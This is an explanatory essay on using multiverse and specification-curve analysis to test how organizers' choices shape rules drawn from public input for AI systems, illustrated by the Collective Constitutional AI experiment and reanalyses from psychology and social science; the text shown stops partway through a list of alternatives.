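# Multiverse and specification-curve analysis of public input on AI behavior

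## How does public input become a rule for an AI system, and where do organizers choose?

Multiverse analysis tests how much a result depends on choices that the analyst could reasonably have made differently. The analyst lists the defensible alternatives at each step between raw data and conclusion, runs all the combinations or a sample of them, and reports the spread of results. A specification curve plots these results in order of size, above a panel that shows which choices produced each one. Both methods come from empirical science, mainly psychology, where competent teams can analyze the same data and reach different answers.

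In a public-input process, organizers collect views from a defined public and convert them into guidance for how an AI system should behave. They choose whom to ask, which proposals people see and how to combine the votes, and other organizers might choose differently. Nobody appears to have published a full multiverse analysis of such a process, so the evidence about which choices matter is partial.

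One case shows where organizers make choices. In the summer of 2023 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a San Francisco organization, invited about 1,000 Americans to help write rules for a chatbot. Anthropic was already training Claude with a method called Constitutional AI, which uses a written list of principles, the "constitution". For each prompt in a database, a grader model picks which of two responses better fits a principle, and training steers the new model toward the responses it picked. Anthropic's employees had written the list themselves, borrowing from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The experiment replaced their list with one drawn from the public. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) gives the full account. Several options the team considered and dropped appear only in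 Anthropic's October 2023 blog post of the same name.

### Participants, statements and votes

The team first decided which public to ask. It considered recruiting through social media advertisements, opinion pieces in the media, its own contacts, or chains of referrals starting from groups such as Black in AI. It chose to have a survey company recruit 1,002 US adults as a representative sample by age, gender, income and geography. Race was not a criterion because the company's demographic tools did not cover it.

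Candidates then had to pass a familiarity screen. Two multiple-choice questions asked which topics they had discussed with friends and family in the past month and which they had read news about in the past four months, and only people who picked generative AI both times were admitted. In pilots without the screen, people had submitted off-topic or meaningless text. Huang and colleagues assumed that the screen would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. That assumption seems optimistic, because many people who have heard of ChatGPT may not have recently both read about generative AI and discussed it. "US adults who follow AI news" may describe the sample more accurately.

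Participants voted on Polis, an open-source platform for large online consultations. A Polis conversation consists of short proposals, called statements, such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things." Participants vote agree, disagree or pass on the statements they see, and can add new ones for others to vote on. In this run they had to cast 30 votes before adding a statement, which reduced duplicates and nonsense. The team also considered Remesh and All Our Ideas, and built a prototype on All Our Ideas before dropping it at the last minute. All Our Ideas asks people to choose between two ideas at a time, so it would have produced comparisons between pairs of ideas instead of votes on single statements.

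A new Polis conversation contains no statements, so someone has to write the first ones. The organizers supplied 21 seed statements because people in pilots without seeds had been unsure what to propose. Seven of the seeds were based on Anthropic's existing constitution. The organizers tagged possible seeds by type, such as desired behavior, undesired behavior, rights, risks to humanity and controversy, and aimed for a rough spread across types. Anthropic acknowledged that it could have picked a different set. Huang and colleagues thought the seeds were unlikely to have made a material difference because participants' own statements soon outnumbered them, but they did not test this.

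Participants submitted 1,127 statements, of which 275 survived moderation. The Collective Intelligence Project did the moderating alone, using criteria it had set in advance with Anthropic. It removed statements that were duplicate, hateful, nonsensical, irrelevant or technically infeasible. Where it could, it rewrote a statement instead of deleting it, so "Never sexually harass" became "The AI should never sexually harass users." It removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of reporting anything, though the statement could also be read as an opinion about whose interests a chatbot should serve. Anthropic conceded that reasonable people could disagree with such decisions. A more permissive moderator would have let people vote on the statement, but there is now no way to know how it would have ranked.

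Huang and colleagues report that participants cast 38,252 votes, an average of 34 per person. Dividing by the 1,002 participants gives 38. An average of 34 would need about 1,125 people, so the vote total may date from before the team removed invalid participants. Someone may also have mistakenly divided by the number of statements, 1,127.

### Opinion groups and the consensus score

Polis uses a clustering algorithm to group participants who voted alike, and here it found two of these opinion groups. The figure in the paper shows 708 people in Group A and 386 in Group B, a total of 1,094, which is 92 more than the stated number of participants. Anthropic had explained in its post that the figure shows the raw data, from before the team removed invalid participants and comments, but Huang and colleagues printed the group sizes without that note. The mismatch does little harm, but it reveals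 another decision, since someone had to define "invalid" and then remove at least 92 participants.

Next the organizers needed an aggregation rule, meaning a rule that turns individual votes into a collective ranking. The obvious candidate is the overall share of people who agree. Under that rule a large group can carry a statement that a smaller group strongly rejects, so the team used group-aware consensus (GAC) instead:

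GAC(s) = ∏ P(agree | g, s), multiplied over all opinion groups g

Here *s* is a statement and P(agree | g, s) is the estimated probability that a random member of group *g* agrees with it. *Group Informed Consensus*, a help page from the Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit behind Polis, defines the estimate as the group's agree votes plus 1, divided by the group's total votes on the statement plus 2. The estimate is therefore one half when there are no votes, and a few votes cannot push it to an extreme. For example, if three people vote and all agree, the estimate is 4/5, not 1. A pass counts toward the total, so it lowers the estimate exactly as a disagreement does.

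In the vote data that the team released, the seed statement "The AI should be as helpful to the user as possible" has an estimated probability of agreement of 0.887 in one group and 0.935 in the other, so its GAC is 0.887 × 0.935 = 0.829. A seed statement that would have the AI put the common good above individual preferences or rights has a GAC of 0.571 × 0.620 = 0.354. Huang and colleagues cite this second statement as an example of "lack of consensus across the opinion groups", yet the two groups answered it almost identically. A low GAC can mean that the groups disagree with each other or, as here, that support is lukewarm in both.

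Over all 275 statements the score ranged from 0.04 to 0.96, with a median of 0.70. Each group has the same influence on the product whatever its size, so the smaller one, with roughly a third of the people, could pull down the score of a statement that the larger one liked. The score is meant to allow this, but multiplying approval rates is only one way to do it. Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026), in *The Structure of Bridging*, note that Remesh takes the lowest approval rate in any group, which would give the helpfulness statement 0.887. They criticize both Polis and Remesh for relying on a single division of participants into groups, which may miss other important splits in the population. The Computational Democracy Project, which makes Polis, also warns that the score "can vary significantly" with the groups chosen and that there is no one "right way" to detect them (*Opinion Group*).

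### From a ranking to a constitution

The team decided where to stop in the GAC ranking by matching the number of ideas in Anthropic's own constitution. They counted 95 distinct ideas in that document, split the public's statements into ideas in the same way, and worked down the ranking until they had 95. This put the effective cutoff at 0.723. With two groups, a statement needed roughly 85% agreement in each (0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.723), or higher agreement in one to make up for lower agreement in the other.

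The team matched the developer's document because it had not modified its training algorithms and feared they might fail on a constitution of unfamiliar length or density. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant that the length of the developer's document, not the votes, determined how much of the public's list was kept. Some statements were very close to the cutoff. For example, "The AI should know and respect all religions" has a GAC of 0.722 in the released data.

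Huang and colleagues name several alternatives. They could have picked another threshold. They could have kept every statement and let its GAC determine how often training drew on it, so that a statement just below the threshold would have counted slightly less than one just above it instead of being excluded. Or they could have matched the number of principles in Anthropic's constitution instead of the number of ideas. These counts differ because Anthropic packed several ideas into one principle. Its sixth, for example, covers privacy, independence, reputation, family, property rights and rights of association, while a typical entry from the public is "Choose the response that is most creative." Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* lists 75 principles from the public and 58 from the company. Matching on principles would have cut 17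 entries from the public list and raised the threshold for inclusion.

A high score also did not guarantee that a statement would become a principle. In the released data, "AI should cite the sources of the information it is providing, when possible" has a GAC of 0.911, far above the cutoff, but citing sources is not among the 75 principles. The most likely explanation is that Huang and colleagues looked for statements they could turn into principles suitable for training, a filter they mention only in passing. Deciding what is suitable requires a judgment about the technology, and that judgment can lead organizers to exclude a statement that a very large majority supports.

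In the next step, deduplication, three people separately merged statements that expressed similar ideas and settled their differences by consensus. Ten statements about objectivity and bias, for instance, became four. One reason to merge is that Polis shows each participant only some of the statements, so people may repeat an idea because they have not seen it, and the repetition would give it extra weight in training. But repetition can also show that many people hold an idea. If a dozen strangers independently ask for honesty, perhaps honesty should weigh more. Anthropic wrote that keeping the duplicates would in some sense have preserved majority opinion better, and that it was not sure it had made the right tradeoff.

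The last editorial step was to reword the statements participants had voted on, which took the form "The AI should...", as instructions for a grader model that compares two responses. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful", with little change in meaning. Other conversions changed the meaning more. One seed statement said that the AI should "never" provide information unless very confident of its validity. It became an instruction to choose the response "least likely" to do so, which turned an absolute rule into a comparison. Anthropic had considered a fixed template that kept participants' wording ("Please choose the response that's most consistent with statement X") but decided against it because it departed from the style of a constitution known to work.

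Anthropic then trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. The model with the public constitution showed less social bias than the one with Anthropic's own in all nine categories of a standard test. The two performed about equally on language, mathematics and helpfulness. Human raters judged the model with the public constitution less harmless, by a margin that was only just statistically significant. The team trained a model on only one public constitution, so these findings concern only that one.

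Anthropic added a principle on disability rights from the exercise to the constitution of its Claude 3 models. In January 2026, the company replaced the list format with a long document that explains its reasons to the model. Anthropic reported seeking feedback on that document from outside experts and earlier versions of Claude, but did not mention a public vote.

### Safeguards against the organizers' own judgment

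Huang and colleagues acknowledged that the GAC threshold, the merging of statements and the translation into principles "all introduce researcher degrees of freedom". The term comes from psychology and refers to choices that researchers could reasonably make in more than one way and that may change the result. To limit the influence of these choices, they relied on a quantitative score, had several people do the manual work independently and then reach consensus, and changed participants' wording as little as they could.

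Those precautions address the real risk that one person's taste might influence the constitution. If three people merge statements separately and then compare results, two of them will probably catch an eccentric decision by the third. But all three were following the same instruction to merge duplicates. Their agreement suggests that they understood the instruction alike, but it doesn't show what the constitution would have looked like with the duplicates left in. Similarly, anyone who applies the GAC formula to the same votes and the same two groups will get the same ranking, but repeating the calculation doesn't test the choice of formula or grouping.

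When two careful people split a statement into ideas differently, both versions are probably defensible, and a list of such cases would be a fair guide to where the process could have gone another way. Consensus can hide this evidence, because only the version the pair settles on reaches the constitution. Moderation, which removed far more statements than any later step, had even fewer safeguards because a single organization carried it out.

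We therefore don't know how much the constitution would have changed under other choices, though the effect surely differs from statement to statement. A statement with 95% agreement in both groups should survive almost any reasonable cutoff or aggregation rule, provided the organizers think a model can act on it. Statements close to 0.723 are less certain, and there may be many of them because the median is 0.70. Huang and colleagues suggested "conducting sensitivity analyses on methodological choices" as future work. They also published the anonymized votes and the notebook they used to build the constitution, so other researchers can rerun the later steps.

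## How do multiverse and specification-curve analyses work?

The sensitivity analyses that Huang and colleagues left for future work can use existing methods. Psychologists and statisticians have long dealt with a similar problem, where a researcher could analyze one dataset in many reasonable ways but publishes only one result. Readers can't tell from that result whether an equally careful colleague would have reached a different one.

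### Forking paths

Much of the work on this problem concerns p-values. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the observed one if there is no effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when p is below .05, so a test for an effect that doesn't exist will come out significant about one time in 20. With 20 independent tests of this kind, the chance of at least one false positive is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). A researcher who knowingly tries one analysis after another and reports the one that came out significant is "p-hacking".

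Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argued that the same problem can affect someone who runs only one test. The usual p-value calculation assumes that the researcher would have run that test whatever the data looked like, which often isn't true. Rubin (2017), in a summary also titled *The garden of forking paths*, gives an example from questionnaire research. Researchers use a statistic called Cronbach's alpha to check how consistent the answers to a scale's questions are with one another, and may drop a question that lowers it too far. The same question could be kept in one sample and dropped in another, so a researcher who follows this sensible rule and analyzes the data only once could still have run a different analysis on a different sample.

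Gelman and Loken used the example of a researcher who looks for partisan differences in math skills. The difference might appear in men but not women, or in women but not men, and either pattern could count as support. The researcher may notice a gap among the men, think of a good reason for it and run a single test. Had the gap appeared among the women, they would probably have found a reason for that too. This differs from ordinary multiple testing, in which someone runs many regressions and reports the significant ones, because the researcher may run only one test. Michael Wiebe, an economics student, had objected to Gelman that the example was just ordinary multiple testing, and Gelman discussed the objection on his blog (Gelman (2018), in *Forking paths come from choices in data processing and also from choices*).

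None of this requires dishonesty. Gelman (2014), in *Questions about "Too Good to Be True"*, discussed a study whose researchers had chosen which cases to exclude, which comparisons to make and which colors to study. Their analysis fit their general hypothesis, but so would many others, and they could have chosen the details based on the data. Gelman (2018), in *People are missing the point on Wansink*, worried that talk of misconduct obscures this problem, because critics end up accusing honest people of cheating, and people who know they aren't cheating conclude that their research is fine. The organizers of Collective Constitutional AI were in a similar position. Even with criteria set in advance, they had to decide what counted as a duplicate or as infeasible while looking at the statements.

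One remedy is preregistration, in which researchers publish their analysis plan before they see the data, so that the data can't influence the plan. Multiverse analysis was meant to show what equally reasonable plans would have produced, which preregistration doesn't do.

### One study, 120 analyses

Steegen et al. (2016), in *Increasing Transparency*, observed that researchers partly construct their data. Before running a statistical test, they exclude people, combine questions and sort participants into categories. Each step offers several options, so one set of raw answers can produce many datasets. Steegen et al. proposed running the same test on every dataset except those built from choices that contradict each other.

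Steegen et al. tried this on a study by Kristina Durante and colleagues on whether women's religious and political attitudes shift with the menstrual cycle. In the first experiment, 275 women answered questions about their religiosity, their relationship and the dates of their last two periods. Single women reported being less religious at high fertility than at low fertility, while women in relationships reported being more religious (p = .012). The same pattern appeared in a second experiment with 502 women, along with similar patterns for social attitudes and for the choice between Barack Obama and Mitt Romney.

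Durante's team had to decide which days of the cycle count as fertile. They used days 7 to 14 for high fertility and 17 to 25 for low. Durante and various collaborators had used four other definitions in other papers, such as days 9 to 17 and 18 to 25, so Steegen et al. had five options that the original researchers could not easily reject. There were also two ways to estimate when a woman's next period would start, three ways to classify relationships, three rules about irregular cycles and two about women who were unsure of their dates. That gives 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 180 combinations. Sixty were inconsistent because they used a woman's calculated cycle length to decide whether to exclude her but her self-reported length to date her next period, or the reverse, which left 120 specifications. The second experiment had one more way to estimate the next period, which made 270 combinations,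 of which 210 were consistent.

| Outcome | Published p-value | Specifications with p < .05 |
|---|---|---|
| Religiosity, first experiment | .012 | 7 of 120 (6%) |
| Religiosity, second experiment | .004 | 88 of 210 (42%) |
| Fiscal attitudes | not significant | 8% of 210 |
| Social attitudes | .001 | 49% of 210 |
| Voting preference | .004 | 46% of 210 |
| Donation preference | .002 | 57% of 210 |

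For religiosity in the first experiment, the p-values were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1. Steegen et al. concluded that the effect was too fragile to take seriously. I would put slightly less weight on the count of nonsignificant results alone, 113 out of 120, because some of the alternative analyses exclude women, and a smaller sample tends to raise the p-value even when an effect is real. Still, it is hard to explain that many nonsignificant results by sample size.

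The more useful part of the reanalysis may be the grid in which Steegen et al. show every p-value alongside the choices that produced it. For social attitudes, much depended on a single answer option in the relationship question, "dating or involved with only one partner". The effect was almost always significant when the analyst counted women who chose this option as single, as Durante's team had, but not when the analyst counted them as being in a relationship. No statistical method can settle which classification is right, because the question grouped two kinds of people together. Better wording would have removed the choice and cut the number of specifications to 40 in the first experiment and 70 in the second.

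Steegen et al. acknowledged the method's limits. Someone has to judge which options are reasonable, and people will judge differently. The analysis also doesn't produce a single number for the strength of the evidence, or a threshold above which a finding counts as robust. They suggested averaging the p-values as a first step. The share of significant specifications, 42% in this case, is still hard to interpret. It is well above the 5% or so that would be significant on average if there were no effect. But all 210 specifications use answers from largely the same women, so they tend to come out significant together or not at all, and a single coincidence could produce a high share.

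### The specification curve and its joint test

*Specification curve analysis* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2020) offers a way to judge such a share. An earlier version, *Specification Curve*, which they circulated in November 2015, sets out the method with two worked examples.

An analyst first chooses specifications that make sense as tests of the theory, are statistically valid and don't duplicate one another. For instance, log(x + 1) and log(x + 1.1) compress a skewed variable in almost the same way, so the analyst needs only one of them. The analyst then runs all the specifications, or a random sample if there are too many, and plots the estimates from lowest to highest as a curve. If nearly all the low estimates come from one option and nearly all the high ones from another, the choice between those options affects the result.

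Simonsohn and colleagues' main example was a 2014 paper whose methods were disputed. It reported that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people, supposedly because people take them less seriously. The original analysis excluded the two deadliest storms, Katrina and Audrey, used an 11-point scale for each name's femininity, and tested whether femininity mattered more for storms that did more damage. Other analysts might keep the two storms, classify names simply as male or female, or use a different kind of regression. Simonsohn and colleagues counted 1,728 reasonable specifications. The estimated effect of a feminine name ranged from one death fewer to 12 more, and 37 of the estimates were statistically significant.

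The journal had already printed four letters, each arguing for changes to the analysis that made the effect disappear. Simonsohn and colleagues remarked that the journal could have printed nearly 1,700 such letters, and 37 defending the paper. Almost any change to an arbitrary choice made the original result nonsignificant, so readers didn't need to decide which critic was right about storm damage.

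The joint test then asks whether the curve as a whole is surprising if names make no difference. It has five steps:

1. Choose a number that summarizes the curve, such as the median estimate, the share of estimates with the more common sign, or the share that have that sign and are also significant.
2. Shuffle the names among the hurricanes. Each storm keeps its deaths, damage and year but gets another storm's name, so any remaining link between names and deaths is a coincidence.
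3. Run all 1,728 specifications on the shuffled data and record the summary number.
4. Repeat the shuffling many times. Simonsohn and colleagues did it 500 times.
5. Count how often the shuffled data produced a number at least as extreme as the real data did. That proportion is the p-value for the whole curve.

At least 37 specifications were significant in 425 of the 500 shuffled datasets (p = .85), so finding that many is common when names have no effect. The median estimate, 1.63 additional deaths, was also unremarkable (p = .459).

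In the test of signs, 1,704 of the 1,728 estimates from the real data (99%) pointed toward more deaths from hurricanes with feminine names. The p-value was still .156, because shuffling the names also often produced curves in which almost all the estimates had the same sign. Near-unanimity is weak evidence when specifications share most of their data and differ in small details.

The other example was a field experiment on hiring, in which researchers answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés under distinctively Black names, such as Lakisha and Jamal, or other names, such as Emily and Greg. Simonsohn and colleagues ran 90 specifications, combining two regression models, three samples (men, women or both) and 15 measures of résumé quality. All 90 estimates showed fewer callbacks for Black names, with a median gap of 3.1 percentage points, and 85 were significant. None of the 500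 shuffled datasets matched that (p < .002). The experiment had also suggested that applicants with Black names gain less from a better résumé, but the evidence for this was weaker. Of the 90 estimates, 79 were in that direction but only 13 were significant, and just one of the three joint tests had a p-value below .05.

This procedure tolerates some bad statistics in the individual specifications. In the supplement to the 2020 article, Simonsohn and colleagues simulated data with no effect and analyzed them with a regression whose assumptions the data violated. Each regression on its own gave a false positive more than 40% of the time. The joint tests used resampling to work out what the results would look like with no effect. Their false-positive rate stayed at or just above the intended 5% because the comparison data went through the same faulty regressions as the real data.

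Shuffling assumes that any hurricane could have received any name, which is questionable here. Simonsohn and colleagues point out in the supplement that names before 1979 were all of one gender, so shuffling also breaks the link between names and period. The assumption is more plausible for the hiring experiment because the researchers assigned the names at random. For studies without random assignment, Simonsohn and colleagues recommend other resampling methods to generate data with no effect.

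The plot is easier to apply to public input than the test. For the test, an analyst can shuffle the names to simulate a world where they make no difference. The equivalent for a list of principles is less obvious, because organizers want to know which statements get in rather than whether some effect exists.

### Changing the analysis or changing the sample

The two methods overlap a good deal, but they had different aims at first. Steegen and colleagues varied how researchers prepare the data and kept the statistical model fixed, although they noted that one could vary the model as well. They displayed p-values and left readers to argue about the choices. Simonsohn and colleagues varied the model too, displayed effect sizes and added a formal test. *Multicurious* (Short, Breznau and colleagues, 2026), a guide for researchers in several disciplines, uses "multiverse analysis" as the general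 term and treats the specification curve as one way of displaying the results, with more emphasis on inference. Many papers now follow that usage.

Neither method measures the uncertainty that comes from having asked one group of people and not another. Statisticians often use the bootstrap for that. They draw a new sample from the original participants, of the same size and with replacement, so that some people appear twice or more and others not at all. They repeat the same analysis on the new sample, and do this hundreds or thousands of times. The spread of the results estimates how much the answer would vary from one sample to the next. So the bootstrap changes the people and keeps the analysis, while a multiverse analysis keeps the raw data and changes the analysis. (Simonsohn and colleagues' test also uses resampling, but to find out what curves look like when there is no effect.)

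Two statements from Collective Constitutional AI illustrate the difference, though nobody appears to have run either calculation on them. "The AI should know and respect all religions" missed the cutoff by 0.001. A bootstrap would estimate how often it would clear the cutoff with a different draw of participants, which might well be close to half the time. The statement that AI should cite its sources scored so high that a new draw would almost certainly leave it above the cutoff, but the organizers left it out. Resampling would not reveal the risk of such an exclusion, because every bootstrap sample would go through the same filter.

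The two kinds of uncertainty also need different language. A bootstrap supports statements about probability, given the analysis. Short and colleagues warn against reading a multiverse this way, because agreement among most specifications doesn't make a result more likely to be correct. Researchers choose the specifications rather than drawing them at random, so the share that agrees depends on which ones they include. In the second fertility experiment, 42% of the specifications showed a significant effect on religiosity. Judging by the printed grid, the same data would have given about 55% if Steegen et al. had left out the option of counting women who were "dating or involved with only one partner" as being in a relationship.

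### Current practice

Short and colleagues divide the work into five steps: decide what to examine, define the multiverse, compute it, display the results and interpret them. Most of their advice is about defining the multiverse. They recommend looking for alternatives in the literature or asking experts, and checking combinations as well as single options. An aggressive rule for removing outliers and a complex statistical model may each be fine alone, but together they can give unstable results in a small sample. The order of the analysis steps can also matter. They also discuss when defensible alternatives are similar enough to belong in the same analysis.

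They recommend preregistering the multiverse because someone who runs 500 specifications can still leave out the 100 that don't support their conclusion, or avoid options that they expect to give inconvenient results. A list published in advance makes this harder. They also advise researchers to report how similar the resulting datasets are. If ten exclusion rules all remove the same three people, agreement among the ten is not evidence of robustness.

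The guide is mainly about quantitative research, but Short and colleagues think its principles also apply to qualitative work, where several coding schemes or interpretations may be defensible. The merging of the public's statements, which three people did by hand, is similar, so the analysis can include manual steps like this one.

Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to more complicated methods in *Making Uncertainty Visible*, rerunning three published studies in computational social science. One had found that news outlets cover China more in countries that trade more with it. Across 144 specifications, some models could not be fitted, but all the estimates obtained were positive, and about two thirds were larger than the original. Another study, of friendships in primary school classrooms, had two findings. The first, that helpful children have more friends, held in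 nearly all of 324 specifications. The second, that children befriend others who are about as helpful as they are, was significant in only 47 of them. It depended heavily on whether the analyst measured the difference in helpfulness between two children directly or squared it, a choice few readers of the original would have thought to ask about.

In the remaining study, Lukas Birkenmaier and Clemens Lechner used language models to measure how German politicians present themselves in speeches, social media posts and interviews. They looked for signs of "agency" (roughly, drive and competence) and "communion" (roughly, warmth and concern for others). They tested several algorithms on hand-labeled sentences, chose the language model DeepSeek-V3 because it scored best, and applied it to 15,000 sentences. Politicians from left-leaning parties showed more communion.

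Linde and colleagues asked whether that result depended on the choice of algorithm. They used four language models they could run themselves (Gemma 3, GPT-OSS, Teuken and Llama 3) with different prompts, three smaller models they trained for the task, and support vector machines, an older technique that classified sentences by the words in them. They also varied the training data, the sample of sentences and the final statistical model. These choices gave 960 specifications, of which 288 used one of the four language models.

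Most estimates agreed with the direction of the original finding, and the old support vector machines did about as well as several of the newer methods. The size of the effect varied more. Gemma 3 and Llama 3 gave consistently lower estimates than the other algorithms, so a researcher who used either one would have reported a different effect size from the same speeches. Linde and colleagues concluded that language models are not interchangeable for this kind of work.

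Many specifications also failed, a problem that published papers rarely mention. Teuken never classified more than half of the sentences in any run. Some models ignored the required answer format, and others produced text that no parser could interpret. One of the trained models failed completely in 36 specifications. These gaps were spread unevenly across the political parties, which is serious in a study that compares parties, because a model that skips more sentences from one side can create or hide a difference. A researcher who switched to another model after such a failure without reporting it would probably see the switch as fixing a bug, but it is also a choice that may change the result.

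Two features of the design limit what we can conclude from the 960 results. Linde and colleagues left out DeepSeek-V3 because they considered proprietary models hosted elsewhere impossible to reproduce, so the published analysis is not among the 960. Also, some analyses used 300 sentences from each of seven parties, 2,100 in all, instead of 15,000 drawn at random, and most of their intervals included zero. That could mean that the finding depends on how the speeches are sampled, but an analysis with about a seventh of the data will have wider intervals anyway. The multiverse mixes the two kinds of uncertainty here, and separating them would require a random sample of 2,100 sentences.

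Linde and colleagues say they struggled to decide whether the algorithms belonged in one analysis. The usual standard in machine learning is to use whichever model scores best, which would have excluded the support vector machines and many of the other algorithms. The researchers kept these algorithms because a good overall score doesn't show where a model makes its mistakes, and because other social scientists had already used such methods to measure the same traits.

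## Which alternative choices belong in the analysis?

The spread of results in a multiverse depends on which alternatives the analyst includes. Carelessly chosen alternatives can make a solid finding look fragile, and near-copies of the original analysis can hide how fragile a finding is. Readers can therefore learn little from the spread until the analyst explains why each alternative was included.

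Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, describe a dispute in research on teenagers and screens. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski ran a specification curve analysis on three datasets and concluded that any link between digital technology use and well-being is small. Jean Twenge and colleagues doubted some of their analytic choices, ran their own specification curve on the same datasets, and found a substantial negative association between social media use and well-being among girls. The two teams disagreed about which analyses should count, so running more of them would not have ended the dispute.

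A single bad specification can matter a good deal because, on a cautious reading of a multiverse, any result that appears even once is a possible answer. Rohrer and colleagues point out that this reading makes sense only if every specification is justified, since someone who rejects a specification has no reason to take its result seriously.

### Equivalent, non-equivalent and uncertain alternatives

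Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, suggest that analysts sort the alternatives before seeing any results, by asking whether there is a reason to expect two options to give different answers. One option may be a better measure, the two may estimate different effects, or one may estimate less precisely, for example because it discards half the sample.

Options are equivalent (Type E) and belong in the same multiverse if they address the same question and there is no reason to prefer one of them. Otherwise they are non-equivalent (Type N), and the analyst should drop the worse option, or run it separately if it is interesting in its own right. Often nobody knows whether the options are equivalent, or which is better. Del Giudice and Gangestad call these decisions uncertain (Type U) and recommend exploring each option in a separate analysis.

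Del Giudice and Gangestad think Orben and Przybylski mixed non-equivalent measures. One well-being questionnaire had 25 questions and a reliability of about .80, meaning that roughly 80% of the variation in scores was signal and the rest noise. The multiverse also included scores based on only a few of the questions. Del Giudice and Gangestad estimate a reliability of .14 for a single question and .39 for four, and they count more than 15,000 shortened measures in the analysis. Noisy measures tend to shrink the estimated association, so many of the small estimates were predictable.

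Including poor options also shrinks the share of specifications that are justified throughout. Suppose an analysis has five decisions with two options each, and only one option per decision is justified. Only one of the 32 specifications (3%) then uses justified options throughout. With three options per decision, still only one of them justified, the share falls to 0.4%. The median over all specifications then mostly reflects those with at least one unjustified option, yet the size of the analysis makes it look thorough.

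Del Giudice and Gangestad demonstrated this with simulated data for 300 people, setting the direct effect of inflammation on depression at 0.20. They first combined every option they could think of: 19 ways to measure inflammation from four blood markers, 16 sets of control variables and four rules for outliers. The median effect across these 1,216 specifications was 0.01, and the effect was statistically significant in only 27% of them. A researcher who trusted the median would have concluded that inflammation has no effect.

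They then applied their own criteria. One marker looked weak, so they allowed a combined score with or without it, and they treated three outlier rules as equivalent. They remained unsure whether to control for fatigue. Doing so distorts the estimate if inflammation and depression both cause fatigue, but it is needed to isolate the direct effect if inflammation causes depression partly by causing fatigue. This left two multiverses of six specifications each. Without fatigue as a control, all six effects were significant and lay between 0.14 and 0.16. With it, they lay between −0.04 and 0.01.

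The researchers had created the data, so they knew the first set was correct. With real data, they would have had two clear but contradictory answers and needed more evidence about fatigue to choose between them. Having those two answers is still more useful than having a median of 0.01, because they show that the result depends on the assumption about fatigue.

Researchers who are allowed to exclude options might exclude the inconvenient ones. Del Giudice and Gangestad reply that researchers have to justify each classification with evidence or theory, which readers can check. Rohrer and colleagues are less confident. They argue that classifying an option takes knowledge of both the subject and the statistics, and that uncertain decisions are probably common in social science. Without preregistration, a researcher could also call two options equivalent because their results agree. Even honest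 researchers may classify options differently and so end up with different multiverses.

### Which question is the analysis answering?

In public input, different ways of filling in missing votes may be equivalent. Participants on Polis vote on only some of the statements, so a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement is mostly empty. Many clustering methods need a full table. An analyst could fill each gap with the average vote on that statement, or predict it from people who voted similarly elsewhere. Both methods estimate how the person would have voted. The analyst can compare the methods by hiding some real votes and checking how well each method recovers them. Both belong in the multiverse if they do about equally well, but if one is much worse, the analyst should leave it out.

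The choice between overall approval and group-aware consensus (GAC) is different. In a constructed example, two thirds of the participants belong to one opinion group and one third to another. Statement X has 95% approval in the larger group and 40% in the smaller. Statement Y has 75% in both.

| | Overall approval | GAC |
|---|---|---|
| Statement X | 77% | 0.38 |
| Statement Y | 75% | 0.56 |

X ranks above Y on overall approval but below it on GAC. The rankings differ because overall approval measures how many people support a statement, while GAC measures whether support extends across groups. Neither ranking is an error, and more data would not reconcile them. If an analyst pools the two rules, X might enter the constitution in half the specifications and look unstable, even though the result for X never changes under either rule.

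Rohrer and colleagues describe a similar dispute in political science, where Katrin Auspurg of LMU Munich reanalyzed a large multiverse that had shown highly variable results. Once she settled on one clear question, many of the models were no longer justified, and those models had produced much of the variation. LMU Munich's notice, *New PNAS Letter by Prof. Katrin Auspurg* (2025), quotes the conclusion that "robustness is better assessed with a few thoughtful models than with billions of regressions".

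Narrowing can also go too far. Short and colleagues distinguish defensible options, each of which could pass peer review on its own, from options that are also interchangeable. Which set to use depends on the purpose. An analysis of which statements have support across groups should leave out overall approval, but an analysis of how much the organizers' discretion could have changed the constitution should include it, because the organizers were free to choose it. Both analyses can use the same votes, but the second should report results for each rule separately so that readers can tell a disagreement about values from an unstable estimate.

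The number of opinion groups is harder to classify. Using five groups may reveal divisions that two would hide, but it leaves fewer votes in each group. Collective Constitutional AI collected an average of at most about 140 votes per surviving statement, or 28 per group if divided equally among five groups. An approval rate of 85% based on 28 votes has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The choice between two and five groups therefore affects precision, and perhaps also what is being measured, so it looks like an uncertain decision.

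### What stored votes can and cannot test

Some defensible alternatives can't be tested on existing data. For a re-analysis choice, an analyst can use the stored votes to try alternatives such as a new cutoff, a different formula or another way of grouping people. A collection choice affected what participants saw or who took part, so testing an alternative requires new votes. Short and colleagues similarly note that analysts can't vary how a dataset was collected if someone else collected it.

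Many steps in a public-input process involve both kinds. An analyst can drop the 21 seed statements from the stored votes and rank the rest, but can't find out what participants would have written if they had seen other seeds or none. An analyst can also imitate a stricter moderation policy by deleting statements, but can't imitate a more permissive one, because nobody has voted on the statements that moderators removed. Deleting statements only approximates a stricter policy, because participants would have cast those votes on other statements and might have proposed different ones.

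| Alternative | Likely relation to the original | Testable on stored votes? |
|---|---|---|
| Another way to fill in missing votes | Equivalent if about as accurate | Yes |
| Five opinion groups instead of two | Uncertain | Yes |
| Overall approval instead of GAC | Non-equivalent | Yes, but report separately |
| Stricter moderation | Uncertain | Approximately |
| More permissive moderation | Uncertain | No |
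| Different seed statements | Uncertain | No |
| No screen for familiarity with AI | Non-equivalent, since it changes which public is asked | No |

An analysis of stored votes can therefore show more easily that a result is fragile than that it is robust. Adding defensible specifications may widen the range of results but can't narrow it, so the range from re-analysis choices alone is a minimum. A statement that survives every rerun has been tested only against the alternatives that the stored votes allow.

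### Counting the specifications

A constructed example shows how quickly the alternatives add up. Suppose an analyst has the stored votes from a process like Collective Constitutional AI and considers:

- 2 treatments of the seeds (keep them or drop them)
- 3 moderation policies (the original and two stricter ones)
- 5 ways of grouping participants
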